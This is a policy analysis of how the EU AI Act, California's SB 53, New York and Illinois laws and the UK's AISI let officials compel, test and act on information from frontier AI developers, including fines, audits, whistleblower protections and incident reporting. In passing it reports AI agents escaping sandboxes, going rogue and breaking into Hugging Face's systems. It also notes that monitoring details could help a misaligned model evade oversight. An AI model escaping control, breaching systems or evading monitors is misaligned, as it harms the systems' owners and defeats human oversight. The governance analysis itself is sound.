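Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. In each request, the Commission must state the purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer, according to its *Article 91* page. The developer's lawyers can reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

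If the AI Office asked for the results of every cyber test since January, the developer in the example would have to hand over the missing result or risk a fine for an incomplete answer. Precise requests like this make omissions much riskier, but officials have to think to make them.

The AI Office has held informal technical meetings with developers since 2025. The European Commission says it prefers this approach and will use its formal powers only when the meetings are not enough.

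The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, since Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in their dealings with the AI Office.

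According to Mondaq, the Commission used one set of requests to ask about the safety and security of models, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal meetings, asking for those summaries and for details of how they comply with copyright law. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not name the recipients.

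Article 91 requires developers to supply the information requested about their models, although Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering was optional. According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about some AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer.

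The American states have less routine ways to get information from developers. California's SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services demand the evidence behind a report. The state's attorney general can issue a subpoena, as Rob Bonta did to OpenAI in September 2026, and could use one to get the unredacted safety framework that a large developer must keep for five years. New York's new office can write rules. Writing a rule takes longer than sending a letter, but the rule would apply to every large developer.

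### Testing by the regulator

If the developer in the example denied that its model could plan a cyber attack, the AI Office could evaluate the model to check. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation: the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from EU countries. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

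The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials require much deeper access to a model than customers have, including its weights, its source code, the ability to change its internal state during a test, and any access the developer's own staff have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which dangers the officials are looking for. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

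AISI has no such rights, but The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by May 2026, when the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access. The Commission could not use its Article 92 powers then. It now can, but a developer might argue that they don't cover a model it has never put on the EU market. The Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 by early December.

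California and New York give their officials no right to test a model. Officials can read the test results in a company's filings, and an attorney general who sues can ask the court to make the company produce more evidence.

### Ordering a developer to act

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the EU market. If the developer offers safety commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding.

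According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative, but the list omits Article 55, which covers the duties to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can make a developer reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a developer for breaking Article 55, and its power to restrict or recall a model is not tied to particular articles. The omission therefore matters most when officials only want a missing incident report.

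The July regulation allows the Commission to impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. A court might have to decide how far this power goes, because the Commission created it in a regulation meant to set out procedures.

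### Independent audits

The Illinois law requires the large developers it covers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's files could compare its test records with what it published, and so might find the missing cyber test even if nobody had suspected it was missing. Because the audit requirement starts a year after the law takes effect, a model released in 2027 will probably have been on sale for months before any compulsory audit examines it.

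How much an audit can verify depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI limited them to one week of events. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House accord do not have to send their findings to the government.

Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them and may drop an auditor that finds too many faults. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The register would make it easier to check who an auditor is, but it would not require frontier developers to hire one.

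The EU handles this conflict by letting the Commission choose the experts for its own evaluations. Before appointing one, it must consider shared ownership, staff or funding, and any contracts the expert has had with an AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. But these experts work on individual investigations, and the Act does not require a yearly audit. Signatories of the Code of Practice choose their own evaluators.

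Strict independence rules could leave the Commission with few experts to choose from, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned the work at a developer or under contract to one.

### Protection for employees

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a result is missing from a report. People who work with developers can report possible violations securely through an AI Office tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Companies that build products on a developer's model can complain through a separate channel, and they may notice that the model behaves differently from its documentation.

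The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers bans employers from punishing people who report breaches of certain EU laws, now including the AI Act. It is most useful to people who work in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco would probably depend on California law if her employer fired her for writing to the AI Office.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer cannot punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger. It also cannot use a contract to stop them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who raised the concern every month and brief directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

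The job requirement leaves out many people who could discover a problem. A security engineer who traced strange network traffic to an escaped agent might not be covered, even though her evidence would be better than most. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach of the law. It may protect her less if she reported something dangerous but legal.

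In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Workers must meet stricter conditions if they report to anyone other than their employer or a regulator on an official list. British law does not require frontier developers to report their test results, so an employee could not claim that her company broke a reporting duty by leaving a result out of a voluntary report. She would have to argue that the omission endangered people.

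### What a violation could cost

The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). The same limit applies to breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such distinction. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

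In California, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failure to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but are not covered by the penalty clause. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

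| Company's worldwide turnover | Maximum EU fine | Maximum penalty per violation in California |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | €15 million | None under SB 53 |
| $2 billion | $60 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $600 million | $1 million |

A company with a turnover of $20 billion takes in $1 million, the Californian penalty for one violation, about every 26 minutes. It takes in $600 million, the largest EU fine it could face, in 11 days. Suppose it could win a $50 million contract by hiding a bad test result until the customer had signed. The Californian penalty would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught, unless a court found dozens of violations. The largest EU fine would outweigh the contract if the chance of being caught and fined that much were above about 8%.

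The ratio of 600 to one overstates the difference in some ways. The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the company promised under the Code. A first offence for a late document would presumably draw a much smaller fine. California's penalties can also add up if a company breaks several rules, though SB 53 does not specify whether a report that is ten days late is one violation or ten. The attorney general can also sue under other state laws.

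In another way the ratio understates the difference, because the Commission can take a model off the market. If the company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, three months without European sales would cost it $1 billion. A ban would be a drastic response to a missing test result, but the possibility gives officials a strong position in negotiations.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, so to fine a company that missed one of its deadlines, the Commission would need to show that the company had also broken the Act, for example by reporting an incident with "undue delay". California's deadlines are in the law, which makes it easier to prove that a late filing broke the law there.

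Before the European Commission can fine a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. A new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case is in court.

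### Enforcement up to December 2026

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests were the Commission's first use of its new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the office sent them after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The questions Virkkunen described, on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, closely match the August requests, so the requests reported in October were probably the same letters.

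Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. Whether OpenAI filed an official report in California is still unknown.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. The OpenAI model that did most of the damage was never on sale, and the attack came before the Commission could impose fines. But the companies answered the Commission after 2 August, so it could fine them for misleading it about what happened in July, even if it could not fine them for the attack.

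Information requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found a violation. It had announced no formal proceedings, orders or recalls by early December.

California went further in November, when Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI, seeking an injunction and civil penalties. No court had ruled on his allegations, and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies was also still open. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their states' laws, which had not taken effect.

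### Staff and expertise

Only the AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). Virkkunen told the Parliament that the office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The AI Office's page at the European Commission lists more than 125, which may be an older figure.

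Many of these staff work on other things, such as helping European businesses use AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. These posts may largely overlap with the 38 extra staff reported in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

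Hiring is difficult partly because Commission staff must be EU citizens. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* adds that there is pressure to balance nationalities among the 27 member states and that few Europeans have the right technical skills. The Commission also competes for staff with the companies it supervises, which can pay much more.

The state bodies have less specialised experience. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's Department of Financial Services has overseen banks' cyber security for years, and banks already report cyber attacks to it within 72 hours. That should help it handle incident reports, though judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires different skills. The department can charge developers for its new office's costs, so it depends less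 on the state budget.

The UK's AISI probably has the most experience of testing frontier models. If its budget is eight times that of its American counterpart, it receives around $80 million a year. It has good technical staff but no legal powers. The EU's AI Office does have legal powers, though it is still hiring.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The EU's July regulation requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and to have suitable security. The Commission must consider their security arrangements before appointing them.

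Leaks could also happen when a company defends itself against a fine, because it has a right to see the evidence. The Commission's file might contain a rival's secrets, so only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the unredacted documents. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

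Companies can redact the documents they publish under the state laws, and California exempts the confidential filings it receives, including whistleblowers' reports, from public records requests. This confidentiality makes it safer for companies to be candid with officials, but the public has to trust that officials read the reports and act on them.

In Britain, freedom of information law has exemptions for trade secrets, information given in confidence and national security. AISI's agreements with developers also include confidentiality terms. A developer that disliked how AISI handled its secrets could stop sharing them, so AISI has a strong practical reason to be careful.

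### What British officials can compel

If a company refuses to cooperate, AISI can test the public version of the model after its release, with the safeguards switched on. It can also tell ministers, who can raise the refusal with the company or the US government, as they did in autumn 2026. AISI cannot demand the company's files, fine it or delay the release.

Several regulators can compel some of the same information for other purposes. The data protection regulator can order a company to explain how it handles personal data and can inspect its systems. A company that ignores such an order can be fined up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $800 million, compared with $600 million under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act. The regulator could ask which British users' conversations were used to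 train a model, or what records an escaped agent had copied, but it would have no obvious reason to ask about biological weapons.

Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, can demand information from search engines and from services where users share content. It can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, and managers can be prosecuted if their company withholds information. A developer whose chatbot searches the web may have to answer Ofcom's questions about illegal content. The Competition and Markets Authority can require documents when it investigates a market. It might learn how much computing power a developer buys, but its purpose would be to protect competition or consumers.

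These laws also restrict what a regulator can share, so AISI might not see the answers. In the missing cyber test example, none of these regulators would have clear grounds to demand the result unless the case also involved personal data, illegal content or competition.

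## The arguments for requiring reports and for waiting

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that governments need some information about frontier models. They disagree about whether officials should be able to compel developers to supply it, and about whether anyone yet knows enough to write a good law. The choice is most open in Britain, which has an expert testing body but no reporting law and no leading developer of its own. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.)

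### Whether governments know what to ask for

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by researchers at the think tank, Oxford and Cambridge, argues for caution because experts did not agree on which risks were most pressing, what future models would be able to do or how best to test them. A hurried law could therefore be excessive, badly aimed or soon out of date. The paper's contributors included staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

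Later research on incident reports supports this caution. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the reporting frameworks of the European Commission, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and found no consensus on what an incident report is for. A report that explains why a model failed needs detailed logs and design records, whereas a few lines may be enough to tell officials that something deserves investigation. To spot patterns across hundreds of events, a regulator needs every company to answer the same questions in the same way. Incidents are also hard to count, because a faulty model that gives the same bad advice to a thousand people could be recorded as one incident or a thousand.

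The Tony Blair Institute still recommended "binding risk-management and reporting obligations" for well-resourced developers. It wanted details such as thresholds and formats left to officials, who could then revise them. Uncertainty about those details is a good reason to keep them out of an Act of Parliament, but it would be a reason to have no Act only if officials could not write even the basic questions. Officials elsewhere have already done so. The US Commerce Department sent developers its compulsory survey in January 2024, and the European Commission has published templates for incident reports.

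### Whether compulsion would cost AISI its access

A company may show more to an expert who offers to help than to an inspector who can fine it. The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should never become a regulator because it would lose its standing as a trusted technical body. AISI got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the European Commission did not, which seems to support the argument. But the Commission could not yet demand access, so both bodies depended on Anthropic's consent, and AISI had far more experience testing models.

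Requiring reports could also make the information in them worse. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* warns that if the law makes companies disclose the results of safety tests, some may test less rigorously. A duty to carry out certain tests, like the one in the EU, reduces that risk.

Companies could also meet a reporting requirement with vague or flattering answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined the fact sheets in which AI vendors describe their products to local governments. It recommends that officials not rely on them for rigorous technical evaluation, and suggests that other disclosure systems built on open-ended questions may have the same weakness. The fact sheets were voluntary, so this is a warning about relying on companies' own descriptions in general, not only those required by law.

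The simplest way to protect AISI is to have companies report to someone else, and the Tony Blair Institute suggested giving enforcement to other regulators or to ministers. The US had a similar division in 2024, when one part of the Commerce Department ran the compulsory survey and another later signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The survey evidently did not deter either company from agreeing to voluntary testing, though this is only one case.

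Voluntary access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to British law, as it did for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. A reporting duty might not have got AISI access any sooner, but it could have given British officials the developer's test results while they waited.

### The study of delayed releases

Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and needs them quickly, partly to find security holes before attackers do. She gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools in October 2026 to discover a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. If regulation delayed model releases in Britain, British companies would be slower to fix such flaws. As evidence that regulation already delays releases, she cites a finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

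The figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its researchers listed 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the US or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any delay or non-release.

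They found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages. Since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, the 68 cases probably count a release twice if both markets were affected. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video were affected more than those that handle only text.

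The delays were uneven. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK never waited for a model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European software developers could build products on the model from the day of its US release.

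The 7% figure mostly measures the effect of data protection law, not that of a frontier AI law, which Britain did not have at any point in the study. Data protection law can make it illegal to train on certain information or to offer a product that uses it, so a company may have to change the product before releasing it. A reporting duty would not require such changes, so it would delay a release only if the company had to report some time beforehand or feared what officials might do with the report.

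The study does support a weaker version of Smith's argument, that developers will hold products back from a market of Britain's size if the legal risk is high or unclear. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, but delays were more common in the EU. GovAI attributes this to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. British ministers could therefore reduce the risk of delays by specifying exactly what a company must send and letting it release the model without waiting for a reply. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the researchers, asks only that policymakers treat delay as one factor when designing rules.

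The researchers had to infer companies' motives from public statements, and a company may prefer to blame regulators for a product that was not ready. The headline percentages count a minor update the same as a new flagship model. The study has not been formally peer reviewed.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any releases, but they caution that its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and that the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, when both those rules and California's reporting law were in force, they found no public release that developers had delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK. Five months is too short to prove that reporting laws are harmless, but this is the most relevant part of the study, and it does not support the fear of losing access.

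GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle than European regulation. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. Britain faces that problem whether or not it has a reporting law.

### Duplicate reports and stolen secrets

OpenAI (2025) wrote to California's governor in August 2025 that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. The same argument applies between countries. If the UK also required reports, a developer that already writes a Model Report for the EU and a transparency report for California would have to pay lawyers to write a British version with much the same facts.

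This is a good argument against creating a new British form, but a weak one against requiring reports at all, because Britain could ask for copies of reports filed elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute similarly suggested that AISI need not repeat public-safety tests carried out in another country that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between AISI and the EU's AI Office, suggests that the two set up consistent channels for sharing information on incidents. But the AI Office may not be allowed to share a developer's secrets, so a British law would probably have to require developers to send the copies themselves.

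Every copy of a safety report creates another target for spies and thieves. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details of a company's monitoring could help a misaligned model evade it. They also worry that competitors might speed up their AI research if a company revealed it was moving much more computing power to its own. They think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing only summaries and sending sensitive details to regulators through secure channels.

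*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would also leave a model's architecture, training methods and data out of incident reports that go to other developers. Officials can limit their own requests in the same way, since they don't need a model's weights to learn that it escaped from a test. A government database of ways round safeguards would still be valuable to criminals, even without the weights. A country that isn't confident it can protect such details should ask for fewer of them.

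Fear of leaks can also make companies report less than they should. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for AI agents, cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property have contributed to under-reporting. To protect privacy, the paper favours fixed, fairly broad categories over written accounts. Such reports are safer to store and easier to compare, but they would probably leave out the unusual detail that explains how an agent escaped its developer's control.

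### What developers know and choose to disclose

Supporters of mandatory reporting argue first that developers know things outsiders cannot find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from the gaps in the science. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that regulators may be unable to get the information they need to determine whether the law covers a model used only inside a company.

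In theory, competition can lead companies to publish safety information without any law. If customers assume that a silent company has something to hide, the safest company gains by publishing its test results. The second safest must then publish too, or customers will assume it is no better than the rest. This continues until only the worst company stays silent. Economists call this "unravelling".

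When disclosure is voluntary, the worst performers often stay silent and keep their customers. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites research finding that makers of healthier food tended to use voluntary labels and others often didn't, whereas compulsory labels changed what people bought. Wang and colleagues found that voluntary reporting in AI is similarly uneven. But safety reports are much harder to compare than food labels, so making them compulsory might affect customers less.

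Companies have the least reason to volunteer information about near misses, because they can usually keep them secret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that neither insurers nor voluntary schemes are likely to persuade developers to share near misses that could damage their reputations. It notes that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues on national security grounds that the people defending a country's computer systems should not have to depend on what a single company decides to tell them.

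In September 2026, OpenAI promised to disclose incidents even when it is unsure of their significance, which is evidence for waiting. But it made the promise after the Hugging Face attack had become public, so the promise does not show whether the company would disclose an incident that nobody else had noticed.

Governments could also reward companies for reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses some protection from liability, or credit with regulators for acting in good faith. This might work well for minor events, but a company with an embarrassing secret might still decide that silence was safer.

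### Competition and the companies' own positions

Suppose two developers each discover that their new model can plan a cyber attack. If only one tells the government and the public, it may lose customers for being honest. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* calls this a coordination problem, since each company may refuse to report unless it knows that its competitors will have to as well. A law requiring all developers to report would solve this problem.

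The paper also offers solutions that don't need a law. Only companies that contribute reports would receive safety information from the others, and each company could pay a deposit and get it back gradually by taking part in good faith. These ideas might help companies that already want to cooperate, but the least careful developer could decline to join.

A reporting duty protects careful companies only from the competitive disadvantage of being open. If one developer files a report and also spends three months fixing its model, a competitor could file an equally honest report and release its own model the same day. Protecting the first developer from that head start would require a rule about safety itself.

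OpenAI has changed its position on regulation several times. In 2023 it advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its 2025 letter to California focused on the dangers of inconsistent rules. In June 2026 its paper *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a federal framework that would build on state laws and strengthen CAISI. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53.

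On 9 September the company's head of global affairs went further and called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for:

- common requirements for testing and independent assessment;
- stronger cyber security and clear rules on incident reporting;
- shared ways to measure how close AI systems are to improving themselves without human help.

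Lehane also wants developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models bypass during development or testing, if the models then access, change or destroy protected systems or confidential information. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face and probably the Australian government. The existing state laws do not require developers to notify victims. But the proposal would not cover an agent that escaped from its sandbox and harmed nobody. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but has not yet worked out which ones.

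There are reasons to be cautious about OpenAI's motives. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the company's call to some of its own agents having gone rogue. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the reason for OpenAI's approach to California. Large companies sometimes use regulation to burden smaller competitors, but that is less of a worry here because Lehane wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories. A start-up far from the frontier would have nothing to file.

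Other developers' positions vary. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that includes incident reports, and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI has proposed an American law, which does not commit it to supporting a British one, although Lehane favours internationally compatible rules. The proposal still makes it harder to argue that the whole industry regards compulsory reporting as unworkable.

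### What aviation and other industries show

*Beyond Predictable Paths* explains that a 2014 EU aviation regulation combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. The regulation also requires officials to remove identifying details. In the US, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses confidentially through the Aviation Safety Reporting System without fear of discipline, except in cases of gross negligence, according to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025).

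Mandatory and confidential reporting reveal different events. If an engine fails in flight, many people will know about it, and a legal duty makes sure the authorities hear promptly. If a tired pilot misreads her altitude and corrects the mistake within seconds, she may be the only person who knows, and threatening to punish her would make her less likely to mention it. An AI law could likewise require a developer to report that its agents had broken into another company's computer systems, while an engineer who had briefly given an agent too much access could report it in confidence.

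Aviation also has independent investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that specialist teams investigate American air accidents and publish detailed findings, while AI incident databases have no such teams. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a legal argument that the EU's AI rules should follow aviation by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* also favours a safety board that would look for the root causes of serious incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI chose the outside reviewers and which week they could examine.

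Other parts of the comparison fit less well. Anonymity is easier to protect among thousands of pilots than among a handful of frontier developers, since officials could often guess the company from the details of a test. Airlines also fly the same type of plane for decades, so a lesson from one flight helps on many others, whereas a frontier developer may have replaced its model before an investigation ends. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what to measure in an AI model than about whether a plane is fit to fly.

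AI incidents are also easier to miss than plane crashes. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A reporting law therefore also needs to require developers to look for incidents.

Protection from punishment also needs adapting. It makes sense to spare a pilot who admits an honest mistake, but exempting a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from all liability would be far too generous. A law could bar prosecutors from using the report as evidence but still let them bring a case over the attack it describes.

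Some examples from other industries are less encouraging. CSET found that reporting in American healthcare is fragmented and inconsistent because it lacks a common framework. Several cyber security laws, including the EU's NIS2 directive, require companies to disclose breaches. The claim in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that these laws will help companies learn from each other's failures is a prediction, not a measured result. Flying has become very safe partly because of better engines, training and navigation, so reporting does not explain the whole improvement.

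### Whether reporting answers the claim that it is too early

Supporters describe reporting as a light measure that gives governments the evidence they need before writing stricter rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies already assess the risks before an expensive training run, so sharing that assessment with a government would add little work. The Commerce Department's estimate for its 2024 rule also suggests that the burden would be small.

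The reply works well against one version of the "too early" argument. If ministers mean that nobody knows which safeguards are effective, they can still require reports, because a report doesn't force a company to adopt any particular safeguard and would help ministers find out which ones work. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, points out that some risks appear only when people start using a model. More research before release cannot reveal all of these, so waiting for a complete list of dangers could mean waiting indefinitely. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise describes reports from developers and users as a valuable way to keep learning after release.

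The reply is weaker if ministers mean that nobody knows which facts matter, because a badly designed form could lead companies to spend years measuring the wrong things. But some questions are basic enough to ask now. Officials need to know what a company is training, how it protects the weights, what its tests found and whether a model has got into systems it should not have. They could start with these questions and revise the form each year.

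Another option is to learn from voluntary reports first. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended a voluntary pilot in which leading developers would share test results and information on their use of computing power, to help the government design good regulation (CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*). Starting with voluntary reports was sensible then. Ministers have since had more than three years of voluntary cooperation, so they would now need to explain what they would learn from another year of it.

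Supporters of waiting could argue that Britain can learn from the EU and California without legislating itself. It would see which companies got fined, which deadlines proved unworkable and how much detail the public documents contained. But British officials have no right to see the confidential reports filed there, so Britain would learn a good deal about how reporting laws work and much less about the models. The conditions that ministers set in 2024 for legislating depend heavily on facts about the models.

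Collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself, as Sidhu and colleagues stress, so someone also has to analyse them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the 20 jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. Where reporting duties existed, each company or public body had to report only on its own activities, and no rule required anyone to combine the reports. If three developers each reported a slightly odd escape attempt by an AI agent, officials might never notice that all three agents had used the same trick. AISI's staff could look for such patterns if the law let them see the reports.

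### Academic proposals for a reporting system

Researchers have also studied how to design a reporting system. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set out seven choices a government has to make, beginning with its policy goal. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from banking, where an international committee sets standards and national supervisors apply them. It proposes accepting reports from independent researchers as well as companies' own testers, with AISI and the AI Office coordinating them using a shared format.

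The newest of these papers, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), has criteria for grading countries. The top three grades for disclosure all require a legal duty, so a country that relied entirely on voluntary disclosure could get only the lowest of the four grades. These criteria reflect the researchers' view of good practice and do not show that countries with higher grades are safer.

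| Proposal | Date | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | November 2026 | Judge countries partly on whether they have an official reporting channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and published records |
| *Beyond Predictable Paths* | September 2026 | Add information specific to AI agents to existing forms; protect people who report |
| Sidhu and colleagues | July 2026 | Standard guidelines for monitoring and a common report template |
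| *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* | July 2026 | Early warnings on dangerous abilities, loss of control and security breaches, in a format shared between countries |
| Charnock and colleagues | April 2026 | Disclose the abilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internal models |
| *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* | April 2026 | Deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity |
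| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | July 2025 | Notify the government before large training runs; add risk assessments later |
| *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* | April 2024 | Send commercial details only to governments, and share information on risks with other developers and experts |

Charnock and colleagues are the most specific about what to ask. They would ask a company, for example, how long its internal models typically work without human direction, and what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. California does not require companies to answer either question in their quarterly summaries of internal risks. Officials could use the answers to compare companies, or to notice when one suddenly starts to rely much more on its own models.

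### Reporting without a power to stop a model

Critics object that a report achieves little if officials can't act on it. The Tony Blair Institute accepted that a government needs some way to intervene when the risk is high enough, and noted that companies in other sectors often ignore voluntary codes that nobody monitors or enforces. If the law required only a report, a developer could comply by telling British officials on Monday that its new model can disable a water company's pumps, and still release the model on Friday.

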